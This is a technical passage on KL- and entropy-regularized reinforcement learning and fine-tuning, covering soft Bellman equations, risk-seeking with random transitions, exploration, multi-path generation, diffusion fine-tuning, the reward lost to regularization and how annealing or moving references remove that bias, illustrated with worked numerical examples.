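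In the two-token example, the reference earns 0.5 on average after either first token, so both advantages are zero and the target chooses each token half the time. The probability of aa falls to 0.44. The advantage of starting with a doesn't include the benefit that the improved policy will choose the second token better than the reference does. Zhang states that, in general, token targets of this kind multiply to the response-level optimum only if the logarithms of their normalizers have the same sum along every response. Replacing the advantages with optimal soft values restores the response-level optimum.

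Zhang also notes that transitions are deterministic in plain text generation but may not be when an agent uses tools. A tool's output becomes part of the next state, so transitions stay deterministic only if the history fully determines that output. It may not determine the results of a web search or a user's reply.

### Random transitions and luck

With random transitions, two formulas that look alike have different consequences. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability under the reference, p_ref(τ), contains the reference's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Extending the single-choice formula to whole trajectories suggests the distribution

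p(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

where R(τ) is the total reward. This tilts the actions towards higher reward, but it tilts the environment's random outcomes as well.

Suppose one option is an even lottery between 1 and 0 and the other is a sure 0.6. At β = 0.1 the tilted distribution makes the lottery win in all but about one case in 22,000. The trajectory formula gives the lottery a value of

β log( 0.5 exp(1/β) + 0.5 ) = 0.93

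and so prefers it to the sure reward. The soft Bellman equations average over the outcomes first and give a value of 0.5. With a reference that chooses each option half the time, the two formulas lead to very different policies:

| β | Lottery's value, trajectory formula | Chance of choosing it, trajectory formula | Chance of choosing it, soft Bellman equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
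| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering β removes the objective bias of the soft Bellman policy but makes the trajectory formula worse. As β approaches 0, the formula ranks each action by its best possible outcome, however unlikely. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a lottery that wins once in 50 draws a value of 0.61, which is higher than the sure reward of 0.6.

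Levine's tutorial shows how this problem arises when one treats control as inference. He gives each step an "optimality" event like the one Korbak and colleagues define for a whole text, and conditions on the event occurring at every step. In a deterministic environment, the resulting posterior gives exactly the entropy-regularized optimal policy. In a random one, exact conditioning replaces the expected next value with a softened maximum over outcomes:

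Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

Levine attributes the resulting risk-seeking to an assumption that the agent can influence the environment, with a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. In the lottery, loading an even coin so that it always wins incurs a penalty of β log 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1, and the lottery's value is 1 minus this penalty. The softened maximum is wrong for the lottery because a gambler cannot load the coin, but it is correct in Todorov's control problems, where the controller chooses the transition probabilities and incurs a KL penalty for changing them.

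To correct the inference, Levine fixes the transition probabilities at their true values and looks for the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest, in reverse KL, to the tilted distribution. The transition probabilities cancel, so the resulting policy maximizes expected reward plus entropy. It satisfies the soft Bellman equations with an ordinary average over next states. Control is still a form of inference, but it is approximate, variational inference because no policy can reproduce the tilted distribution exactly.

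A trainer can easily make this mistake when training a model to imitate an agent's transcripts, each weighted by exp(R/β). This method leads to the regularized optimum for plain text. But if the transcripts include random tool outputs or test results, the weights also favour transcripts that were merely lucky, and the model learns to take the risky actions that produced them.

### Unknown environments

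*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) also criticizes the usual inference framework for leaving out the uncertainty that an agent has about its environment while it is still learning. Levine's repair deals with an environment whose probabilities are already known.

The simplest example has N actions. The first always earns 1, and the third and all later actions earn slightly less. The second earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Trying it once reveals which. If the reward is 2, the agent can earn 2 in every later round, and if it is −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with taking the first action. But the second action's expected reward is 0, so a policy based on exponentiated expected rewards seldom tries it. With ten actions and β = 0.1, it does so about once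 in 200,000 rounds.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the average total shortfall of several algorithms on this problem. The shortfall is 1.5 for the best possible strategy and 2 for Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. For soft Q-learning, which acts on estimated soft values, the shortfall grows with the number of actions, even at the best temperature. In a harder test, the agent must move right at every step across a grid to reach the only reward, and each move carries a small penalty. Unlike soft Q-learning, Thompson sampling still works well on large grids.

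Their remedy, K-learning, averages exp(Q/β) over the agent's beliefs about Q. In practice, it adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried and adjusts the temperature on a schedule. In the simple example, this average gives the unknown action a value of 1.93 at β = 0.1, well above the safe action's 1. The same calculation overvalued the lottery, but here optimism helps because the unknown reward is fixed. If the first trial goes well, the agent can collect the same reward every time it repeats the action. A lottery is drawn afresh each round, so winning once doesn't make another win more likely.

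The criticism concerns how an agent learns about an unknown environment. In a known environment, the soft Bellman equations still describe the regularized optimum, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the usual algorithms perform very well where exploration is not the difficulty. They also warn against reading π*(a|s) as the probability that action a is the best. In the lottery example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 chooses the lottery 27 percent of the time, although the sure reward is certainly better on average.

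### Entropy and the number of choices

An entropy bonus can change a policy's route even when every transition is deterministic. Suppose option A ends the episode with a reward of 1. Option B gives 0.8 and leads to a state with ten final actions, all of which earn nothing more. Choosing among the ten at random earns an entropy bonus of β log 10. At β = 0.1, the soft value of B is

0.8 + 0.1 log 10 = 1.03

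This exceeds the value of A, so the optimal policy chooses B 57.5 percent of the time. Under a KL penalty towards the uniform policy in each state, choosing among the ten at random incurs no penalty and adds no bonus. B is then worth 0.8, and the optimal policy chooses it 12 percent of the time.

The two objectives share an optimum for a single choice, but here the options leave different numbers of later actions. In a state with k(s) actions, the entropy bonus equals the KL penalty plus an extra reward of β log k(s). These extra rewards are guaranteed to sum to a constant only if every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that KL to a uniform reference reduces to entropy regularization up to an additive constant, which is correct in their setting because the action set and the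 number of steps are fixed.

Episode length can have a larger effect than the number of final actions. Suppose an agent has four actions in every state, earns 1 for reaching a goal that ends the episode, and earns nothing otherwise. At β = 0.1, moving at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.139 per step. With γ = 0.99, doing so forever earns a discounted total of 13.9, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. The optimal policy under the entropy bonus therefore avoids the goal. Under a KL penalty to the uniform policy, moving at random forever is worth zero, so the agent has a reason to reach the goal.

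Annealing removes the incentive to accept a lower reward, but the optimal policy can still favour one of two equally rewarded options because it leads to more later choices. If option B also earned 1, its soft value would be 1 + β log 10. The bonus shrinks with β, but the policy formula divides it by β, so the optimal policy chooses B ten times in eleven at every positive β. Belomestny and colleagues describe the low-temperature limit as roughly uniform over the best actions. This holds for a single choice, but over several steps the limit favours actions that leave more equally good choices open later.

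With a uniform reference, the effect of the KL penalty depends on how the engineer divides a decision into steps. If the agent in the original example chose at once among eleven actions, namely A and the ten versions of B, the reference would give B ten elevenths of the probability. The KL-regularized policy would then choose B 57.5 percent of the time. The entropy bonus produces the same percentage with either arrangement because it counts complete routes. The KL penalty depends on the probabilities that the reference gives to those routes, and splitting or merging decisions changes those probabilities when the reference is uniform at each step.

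### Objects with several routes

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that build an object piece by piece, such as a small molecule from fragments. The program should produce each object x with probability proportional to exp(R(x)/β), so that its outputs are varied but favour objects with high reward R(x). An entropy bonus gives each route to x, rather than x itself, a probability proportional to exp(R(x)/β). If the program can add the fragments in different orders, several routes lead to the same molecule and their probabilities add up, so the program produces molecules with more routes too often.

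In the paper's example, three molecules are possible and two routes lead to one of them. If all three have the same reward, the optimal policy produces that molecule with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, instead of 1/3 each. The distortion can be far larger. If a program can assemble ten distinct items in any order, 3.6 million routes lead to the complete set. At β = 0.1, this favors the set over an object with only one route as much as an extra reward of 1.5 would.

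Deleu and colleagues remove the distortion by correcting the reward, extending a result of Tiapkin and colleagues. For each partly built object s′, one chooses a probability distribution P_B(s|s′) over the states s that could have come immediately before it. Each step from s to s′ then earns an additional

β log P_B(s|s′)

With this addition, the optimal probability of a route is proportional to exp(R(x)/β) times the product of the backward probabilities along it. These products sum to 1 over all routes to an object, because they are the probabilities of the different ways to take it apart. The object's probability is therefore proportional to exp(R(x)/β), regardless of how many routes lead to it. This holds for any backward distribution. In the illustration, splitting the backward probability evenly between the two predecessors halves the weight of each route.

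Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks in 2021 as another way to avoid this distortion. These networks learn an amount of flow for each step, such that the flow into each partly built object equals the flow out of it, and the flow out of each finished object x is exp(R(x)/β). Choosing each step with probability proportional to its flow produces objects with the intended probabilities. Deleu and colleagues prove that some training methods for these networks are equivalent to established entropy-regularized algorithms with the corrected reward.

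Text generation needs no correction, because each partial token string has only one predecessor, so P_B = 1 and the additional reward is zero. A KL penalty also avoids the problem, even when several routes lead to the same object, provided the reward depends only on the finished object. The optimal probability of an object is then its total probability under the reference, over all routes, times exp(R/β)/Z. Any bias in the reference towards objects with many routes carries over to the optimum, but the regularization does not add to it.

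### Starting noise in diffusion models

Diffusion and flow-matching image generators turn random noise X_0 into an image X_1 over many steps. Engineers who fine-tune such a model with a reward r(X_1) usually want the same result as for a language model, with each image's original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalized. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adjoint Matching* that adding a KL penalty to the generation steps does not in general achieve this.

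Fine-tuning changes the steps but leaves the distribution of the starting noise as it was. For each starting noise, the optimum tilts the images that can follow from it and normalizes them separately. The joint distribution of noise and image becomes

p*(X_0, X_1) = p_base(X_0, X_1) exp( (r(X_1) − V(X_0))/β )

where p_base is the original model and V(X_0) is the soft value of the starting noise. The term V(X_0) is unwanted, since it cancels the advantage of noise that tends to lead to good images.

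Suppose the original model produces a good image with probability 0.9 from half of all starting noise and with probability 0.1 from the other half, so half its images are good. Good images earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, with β = 0.5. In the intended distribution, 88 percent of images are good. Fine-tuning the steps raises the two success rates to 98.5 and 45.1 percent, which average only 72 percent. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe that this kind of fine-tuning has no effect if the starting noise fully determines the image, as in flow matching without added noise.

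The mathematics is the same as for the lottery, since the starting noise is a random event outside the policy's control. Here, though, the engineer wants the trajectory formula, because the noise is part of the generator and favouring noise that leads to high reward would harm nobody. In a language model, the prompt plays the same role as the starting noise, but normalizing separately for each prompt is right because users choose the prompts and the model should answer all of them.

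To solve this problem, Uehara and colleagues proposed training a second model to generate better starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead use what they call a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much randomness during the generation steps that the final image no longer depends on X_0. The soft value V(X_0) is then the same for all starting noise and is absorbed into the normalizer. An adjustment to the steps compensates for the added randomness, so the original model still produces the same distribution of images. They report that combining this schedule with a new training algorithm gives more realistic images than earlier methods and keeps good diversity.

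The schedule is difficult to run near the start. In the common form of flow matching, the share of noise falls linearly as time t goes from 0 to 1, and the variance of the added randomness is 2(1 − t)/t per unit of time, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that an implementation has to cap the variance there and take smaller steps to stay accurate. Other schedules avoid the extreme noise, but according to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), training with one of them ties the fine-tuned model to the same schedule whenever it generates images.

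## How much reward is given up, and what annealing recovers

Regularization keeps the optimal policy near the reference policy, or keeps its entropy high, at the expense of some reward. The loss is at most proportional to β, and in problems with finitely many states and actions, it eventually shrinks much faster than β as β approaches zero.

### A bound for any problem

Let R(π) be a policy's expected discounted reward, and let D(π) be its expected discounted sum of KL divergences from the reference over the states it visits. The regularized objective is J(π) = R(π) − βD(π), and π* maximizes it. Let π_opt be any policy that maximizes plain reward. Then

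R(π_opt) − βD(π_opt) = J(π_opt)

J(π_opt) ≤ J(π*) = R(π*) − βD(π*)

R(π*) − βD(π*) ≤ R(π*)

The second line holds because π* maximizes J, and the third because a KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives

R(π_opt) − R(π*) ≤ βD(π_opt)

If several policies maximize reward, the one closest to the reference gives the tightest bound. Müller and Cayci give this short proof in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* and point out that it assumes nothing about the rewards or the form of the penalty.

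For a single choice with one best action, D(π_opt) is the logarithm of one over that action's reference probability. The loss in reward is at most 0.69β if the reference takes the best action half the time, and at most 13.8β if it does so one time in a million. If the reference already maximizes reward, no reward is lost at any β.

The reward lost to an entropy bonus has a similar bound. Geist and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a family of regularizers, the loss is at most β times the regularizer's largest size in any one state, divided by 1 − γ. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) restates this result. With m actions the entropy is at most log m, so *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that the entropy-regularized optimum is approximately optimal for plain reward. The approximation can be poor over long horizons. With four actions, β =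 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 13.9, which is uninformative if the agent can earn at most 1. An agent that avoids its goal to keep collecting the bonus loses nearly all of the reward it could have earned.

The last line of the proof discards the term βD(π*). Keeping it gives a smaller bound, β(D(π_opt) − D(π*)). In the worked example with reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 0.5, 1), the reward given up at β = 0.1 is 0.0102. The simple bound, βD(π_opt), is 0.230, and the smaller one is 0.0122. The simple bound is loose here because the regularized optimum π* is already close to the reward maximizer π_opt, so the discarded term is nearly as large as βD(π_opt). However, computing the smaller bound requires knowing π*.

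### Why the loss can shrink exponentially

If two actions' rewards differ by 0.2 and the reference is uniform, the optimal regularized policy takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2/β)) and loses 0.2 reward each time it does.

| β | Probability of the worse action | Reward lost | Linear bound, β log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.0036 | 0.035 |
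| 0.02 | 0.000045 | 0.000009 | 0.014 |

Dividing β by five also divides the linear bound by five, but it divides the loss by about 2,600.

Müller and Cayci prove that the same thing happens over many steps in any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent can reach every state. The loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/β), up to a factor that is polynomial in 1/β. Here Δ is the smallest value of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over all states s and all actions a that are not optimal in s, where V* and Q* are computed for plain reward, without a penalty. This difference is the reward lost by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. A lower bound of the same form shows that the exponent cannot be improved.

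In a problem with many steps, Δ can be much smaller than the rewards. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.99, and one of its actions is to stand still. Standing still once delays the reward by one step, which reduces the discounted return by at most 0.01. Δ is therefore at most 0.01, and the loss starts to fall exponentially only when β is well below 0.01.

The polynomial factor in the upper bound, (1/β)^c, also matters. Here c is D(π_opt) for the reward-maximizing policy nearest the reference. If that policy is deterministic, the reference chooses uniformly among four actions, and γ = 0.99, then c is 139. With Δ = 0.1, the exponential factor outweighs the polynomial one only when β is below about 0.00008. At that β, the linear bound already limits the loss to about 0.01. The exponential theorem correctly describes the loss as β approaches zero, but at a practical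 β the linear bound may be more informative.

The two bounds are consistent because the exponential one depends on the problem's own Δ. If the gap between two actions can take any value, the worst gap for a given β is about 1.28β, which gives a loss of about 0.28β. With continuous actions, there is no smallest gap. If the reward is −a² for a real number a and the engineer adds an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance β/2, so the expected loss is β/2. For a robot with six such joints, the expected loss is 3β, and halving β only halves it.

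Whether the loss shrinks exponentially also depends on the form of the penalty. Müller and Cayci study penalties whose second derivative grows like π(a)^(−σ) as an action's probability approaches zero, with σ greater than 1. With these penalties, the loss shrinks only as fast as β^(1/(σ−1)). For a single choice, the forward KL has σ = 2, so its loss is proportional to β when β is small. In the two-action example at β = 0.02, a forward KL penalty gives up 0.0095 of reward, about a thousand times as much as the reverse KL. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same slow shrinkage kept the success rate near 0.90 at β = 0.1.

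### The path from the reference to the best policy

The proof of the exponential rate relies on a connection between regularization and ordinary training. Natural policy gradient is a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, not by how much the parameters change. When the policy is a table with one entry for every state and action, each step multiplies π(a|s) by exp(ηA(s, a)) and renormalizes. Here η is the step size, and the advantage A(s, a) is the expected return after action a minus the current policy's expected return from s. As the steps become very small, training becomes a continuous process in which

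d log π_t(a|s)/dt = A_t(s, a)

This equation has no penalty, but if training starts from the reference, the policy at time t is exactly the regularized optimum for β = 1/t. Lowering β from infinity towards zero therefore traces the same curve as training on plain reward. Optimization theorists call such a curve the central path.

For a single choice, this is the earlier rule for how an action's log probability changes with 1/β, since the action's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. The result is less obvious over several steps, because changing the policy in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. Müller and Cayci therefore describe a policy by ν, the list of discounted frequencies of all state–action pairs. Expected reward is linear in ν, and the KL penalty is a convex function, Φ(ν). At the regularized optimum, the slope of the reward equals β times the slope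 of Φ in every direction in which ν can change. With β = 1/t, the slope of Φ must therefore grow in proportion to t. Differentiating this condition with respect to t gives the equation for gradient ascent on reward, with distances measured by the curvature of Φ. In terms of policies, this is natural policy gradient.

The path also explains the two parts of the exponential bound. The linear bound limits the loss after time t to at most c/t, so each action's advantage is within c/t of its final value. A suboptimal action's final advantage is −Δ or lower, so its log probability falls at a rate of at least Δ − c/t. Integrating over time gives a total fall of about Δt − c log t. Exponentiating turns the first term into exp(−Δ/β) and the second into the polynomial (1/β)^c.

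Stopping training early therefore acts as a KL penalty. For a single choice with exact gradients, this equivalence holds even when the updates are large. For example, 20 updates with step size η = 0.5 give t = 10, which produces the same policy as training to convergence with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. For a sequence of choices, the equivalence is approximate unless η is small. It is at best a guide for neural networks, because they share parameters between states and are trained with noisy gradients and other optimizers.

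### Which optimum the path reaches

If several policies earn the maximum reward, the path ends at the one nearest to the reference, as measured by D(π). For a single choice, this gives the earlier rule that tied actions share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

When decisions span several steps, an entropy bonus favours actions that leave more good choices open, even as β approaches zero, and a KL penalty can do the same. Suppose an agent chooses a or b, then chooses between two further actions, with a uniform reference and γ = 1. After a, both further actions earn 1. After b, one earns 1 and the other earns 0. Both a and b are optimal first moves, because each can lead to a reward of 1. But after b, an optimal policy must always take the action that earns 1, which adds log 2 to its divergence from the reference. The optimal policy closest to the reference therefore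 chooses a two thirds of the time, and annealing β to zero leads to this policy rather than to an even split.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the even split with a method called temperature decoupling. It describes the even split as the most diverse optimal policy because it does not favor any optimal action over another. The method computes soft values at one temperature, then forms the exponential policy from those values at another. In the example, if the first temperature is a tenth of the second, the odds of a over b fall from 2 to 2^0.1, and the policy chooses a 52 percent of the time. The odds approach 1 as the ratio of the first temperature to the second approaches zero. At any positive temperature, the resulting policy is not optimal for the regularized objective. Its advantage is that it approaches the even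 split, and the paper proves that the distribution of returns also converges.

### Choosing β for a limited number of steps

So far the trainer has found each regularized optimum exactly. With a limited number of steps, β also affects how close training gets to that optimum. Entropy or a KL penalty adds curvature to the objective, and natural policy gradient then converges geometrically, with each step multiplying the error by about 1 − ηβ. With η = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes 22 steps at β = 0.1 and about 2,300 at β = 0.001. Raising β therefore speeds up convergence, but the policy it converges to is further from the one that maximizes reward.

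In the standard analysis, the error after k steps is the sum of the bias, which is at most of order β, and the error from unfinished optimization, which is about exp(−ηβk). Setting β = log k/(ηk) reduces the second term to 1/k and makes the total of order log k/(ηk).

If the bias is really of order exp(−Δ/β), this choice makes β too small and uses steps to reduce a bias that is already negligible. Müller and Cayci instead balance the two exponentials by setting β = √(2Δ/(ηk)), which gives an error of order exp(−√(Δηk/2)), again up to a polynomial factor. With Δ = 0.2, η = 1 and 1,000 steps, β rises from 0.0069 under the older choice to 0.02. Ignoring constants and polynomial factors, the guaranteed error falls from 0.0069 to 0.000045. An engineer seldom knows Δ, but any β proportional to 1/√(ηk) still gives an error that falls exponentially in the square root of the number of steps.

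Even this improved rate is worse than the rate without a penalty. They also prove that unregularized natural policy gradient has an error of order exp(−Δηk), where the exponent contains k instead of √k. To show the difference, the table gives the reward lost in the two-action problem when training starts from the uniform reference, with η = 1 and exact gradients.

| Steps | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | No penalty |
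|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.0070 | 0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.0037 | 0.000034 | 0.0000000004 |
| unlimited | 0.024 | 0.0036 | 0.000009 | 0 |

After 20 steps, the policy trained at β = 0.1 is the closest to its own regularized optimum, but it has also lost the most reward. The penalty speeds up convergence to that optimum without speeding up progress in reward. With exact gradients and natural policy gradient, there is therefore no reason to add the penalty if only reward matters. Any benefit from a temporary penalty must come from factors this setting leaves out, such as exploration, noisy estimates and less well-behaved optimizers.

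### Lowering β as training proceeds

Lowering β during training can provide the penalty's help early and a small bias later. An early theoretical result showed that SARSA, which learns action values from the actions it takes, converges to the optimum if it chooses actions by the exponential formula with a suitably decaying temperature. Experiments with soft Q-learning increased 1/β linearly during training. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) gives convergence rates for a large class of such methods, including soft value iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equations repeatedly.

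Their analysis treats the regularization at each iteration as an error in an ordinary algorithm. Later iterations shrink an error made at iteration t by a factor of γ each, so after N iterations the total is proportional to

Σ_t γ^(N−t) β_t

plus a term of order γ^N for the error in the starting values. If β falls more slowly than γ^t, the most recent temperatures dominate this sum and the final error is proportional to β_N. This covers schedules such as 1/t, 1/√t and even 1/log t, all of which reach the optimum eventually. If β falls faster than γ^t, the starting error dominates and the method converges as fast as it would without regularization. With γ = 0.99, that means more than halving β every 69 iterations.

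These rates apply to the learned values, and the policy can lose less reward than the rates imply. For example, when two actions tie for the best reward, an entropy bonus raises the soft value by β log 2, but the policy loses no reward by choosing either.

Smirnova and Dohmatob acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which schedule to use, since the amount of exploration needed depends on the problem. If β falls too fast, the agent explores too little. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.2 more, but the agent at first estimates that it is worth 0.1 less. At β = 0.5, the agent still tries it 45 percent of the time and soon corrects the mistake. At β = 0.02, it tries it about once in 150 rounds. Other researchers have shown that value-based methods tolerate estimation errors better at higher temperatures, which is another reason not to lower β while the values are still inaccurate.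 If β falls too slowly, the agent knows which action is better but still sometimes takes the worse one. With the same true gap of 0.2, a run that ends at β = 0.1 loses 0.024 per choice on average, however good its estimates.

In a cliff-walking task, where an agent must cross a grid beside a drop, the error of soft value iteration closely followed the predicted rates. The intermediate policies also took safer routes. That makes sense because the agent's values account for its own randomness, so a path along the edge is worth less if the agent will sometimes step sideways by accident. This caution disappears as β approaches zero, so a schedule that removes the bias also removes the safety margin.

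One schedule for natural policy gradient lowers the regularization exponentially while increasing the step size, and its error shrinks like γ^k. Müller and Cayci note that a related method reaches the same rate without any regularization, so here too annealing removes the bias but does not converge faster than plain reward maximization when gradients are exact. Resetting the reference to the latest policy during training can also remove the bias, even with β fixed.

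### Letting measurements set β

A schedule fixes β in advance. Another approach fixes the amount of entropy or divergence and lets the training program find the β that produces it. For a KL penalty, the problem becomes

maximize E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ d

where d is a budget in nats. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a penalty, β(KL(π‖π_ref) − d), so β is now the multiplier and not a number the engineer chooses. The correct β minimizes β log Z + βd, whose derivative is d minus the divergence of the current optimum. A program can therefore raise β when the measured divergence is above the budget and lower it when the divergence is below.

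The multiplier β is also the rate, in reward per nat, at which the optimal expected reward rises as the divergence budget increases. In the worked example, a budget of 0.30 nats gives β = 0.5, so increasing the budget by 0.01 nats raises expected reward by about 0.005. If the budget exceeds log 10, or 2.30 nats, the reward-maximizing policy satisfies the constraint, so the multiplier is zero and there is no bias. When a single budget covers the average divergence over many prompts, all the prompts share one β, and the policy moves furthest from the reference on the prompts where doing so raises reward the most per nat.

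Ziegler and colleagues used a simple controller of this kind to fine-tune language models. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. β can therefore change by at most 2 percent per update, and doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The limit keeps one unusual batch from disturbing training, but it also lets a badly chosen starting β affect the early part of a run.

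Haarnoja and colleagues made the same change in a later version of soft actor-critic, but they set a minimum entropy instead of a maximum divergence. The algorithm raises β when the policy's entropy is below this target and lowers it when the entropy is above. Their usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. It can be negative because the entropy of continuous actions depends on the logarithm of a width. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1. If each action dimension runs from −1 to 1, the target roughly corresponds to choosing uniformly from 18 percent of that range.

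With an entropy target, the policy no longer depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the reward in one action dimension is −κa², where κ sets its scale. A normal distribution with an entropy of −1 has a variance of 0.0079, which requires β = 0.016κ. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies β by ten and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy is still biased, and loses 0.0079κ of reward in expectation, because the target requires that much randomness. Automatic tuning chooses β well for a given target, but only changing the target can bring the policy closer to the reward maximizer.

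### Low regret on the wrong objective

Claims about how quickly an agent learns also depend on which of the two objectives is used. Zhao and colleagues' bound grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, an improvement on earlier bounds that grew like √T, but it measures only the shortfall from the regularized optimum.

The reward lost at that optimum can add up to far more than the reward lost while learning. In the two-action example at β = 0.1, an agent with zero regularized regret would earn about 24,000 less over a million rounds than one that always took the better action. A standard algorithm for learning which of m actions is best has a regret of order √(mT) over T rounds, which here is about 1,400. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* finds that when β is above √(m/T), the regularized regret is of order m/β, apart from logarithmic factors. When β is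 below that threshold, it is of order √(mT), as in the unregularized problem.

The boundary lies where the reward lost to regularization becomes comparable to the reward lost while learning. With two actions and a million rounds, it is at β = 0.0014. For the worst possible reward gap between the actions, regularization then gives up 0.28β per round, or about 400 in total, which is of the same order as √(mT). So in the regime with the fast guarantee, regularization may give up more reward than an ordinary learner would lose.

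The number of samples follows the same pattern. An agent needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε) to come within ε of the regularized optimum. To come within ε of the maximum reward in every problem, it must also make β proportional to ε, which raises the requirement to 1/ε², the usual rate for plain reward. Zhou and colleagues obtain a 1/ε rate for a regularized objective when learning from expert demonstrations, but they say it does not directly carry over to the unregularized objective, because one must also count the regularization bias and the dependence on the regularization weights. The faster rates therefore help someone who wants the regularized optimum itself, but in the worst case they largely disappear for someone who added the penalty only to learn faster.

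### Acting on the most likely action

Much of the loss comes from sampling, so an engineer can sometimes recover it after training by always taking the policy's most likely action. For a single choice with a uniform reference, the most likely action is the best one at every β, so taking it reduces the loss to zero. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic using the mean action instead of a random sample. With a reward of −κa², the mean is the best action, although the policy's samples lose 0.0079κ on average.

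With an uneven reference policy, always taking the most likely action recovers the full reward only if β is small enough to make the best action the most likely. In the worked example at β = 1, the most likely action is still the first, which has a reward of 0, while sampling gives an average reward of 0.38. At β = 0.1, the most likely action is the third, which has the full reward of 1. Ranking actions by π*(a)/π_ref(a) avoids the problem because this ratio is proportional to exp(r(a)/β), so it is always largest for the best action. For a trained network, the ratio is unreliable for actions that both policies rarely take, since a small error in either probability changes it a lot.

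Over several steps, always taking the most likely action can lose more reward than sampling from the policy. The agent in the earlier example chooses between ending an episode with a reward of 1 and earning 0.8 on the way to a state with ten equally good final actions. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.1, it takes the second option 57.5 percent of the time, so sampling loses 0.115 on average. Always taking that option, which is the more likely one, loses 0.2. Choosing the most likely action removes the randomness from the final policy, but the values used to compute that policy still include the bonus the agent expected to collect later.

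## Fixed references, moving references and the final policy

Lowering β can remove objective bias, and so can moving the reference policy while leaving β unchanged. A KL penalty changes the final policy only if its reference stays fixed while training converges. If the reference keeps following the policy, the penalty limits the size of each step but not where the steps eventually lead. β then controls the step size, with a larger β giving smaller steps.

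### Replacing the reference after each round

Suppose a trainer finds the regularized optimum, makes it the new reference and trains again at the same β. For a single choice, the first round multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. The second round does the same to the result, so after K rounds

π_K(a) = π_ref(a) exp(K r(a)/β) / Z

This is also the optimum of a single round with weight β/K and the original reference. If β differs between rounds, the equivalent single weight is 1/(1/β_1 + … + 1/β_K).

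With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. If the original reference succeeds once in 100 attempts and β = 1, the success rate is 0.027 after one round, 0.60 after five and 0.996 after ten. A fixed reference gives the same three rates at β = 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Resetting the reference each round therefore has the same effect as annealing β, even though β itself stays constant.

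The rule also holds in multi-step problems, including those with random transitions, if each round solves the whole regularized problem. Adding the soft Bellman equations of K rounds and dividing by K gives the soft Bellman equations of one round at β/K. In the limit, the original reference affects only how the policy divides probability among equally good actions.

Real training runs do not reach the optimum in each round. Song and Zhu (2026) measured the shortfall in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next safety test from a set of eight and, separately, the next of 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. With so few options, they could estimate the model's probabilities by counting how often it chose each one in 4,096 samples from each starting point. Training ran for eight rounds with β = 0.375 and a new reference each round, so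 the formula predicts an equivalent weight of 0.375/8, or 0.047, at the end.

To find the actual weight, they used a consequence of the exponential formula. Between any two rounds, the rise in expected reward times the rise in 1/β should equal the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the two policies. The measured weights were 3.04 times the prediction in the first task and 3.45 times in the second, so eight real rounds moved the model only about as far as the formula predicts for two or three. After this correction, the predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89, which suggests that the formula described the direction of training fairly well.

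### Penalizing distance from the previous policy

Some algorithms move the reference at every update. Trust-region methods maximize an estimate of the reward while limiting the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one. The limit is useful because the data come from the previous policy and provide little information about policies that behave very differently. Mirror descent, a general optimization method, subtracts a penalty for distance from the current point instead of setting a limit. If the penalty is a KL divergence and the problem is a single choice, each update is one round of the calculation above.

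These methods approach a reward maximizer for a simple reason. Keeping the previous policy π_k incurs no penalty, so the new optimum must score at least as well:

E_{π_{k+1}}[r] − β KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) ≥ E_{π_k}[r]

Expected reward therefore rises whenever the policy changes. In the exact calculation for a single choice, the policy stops changing only when every action it takes has the same reward. The best action starts with positive probability, and that probability never falls, so the shared reward must be the highest.

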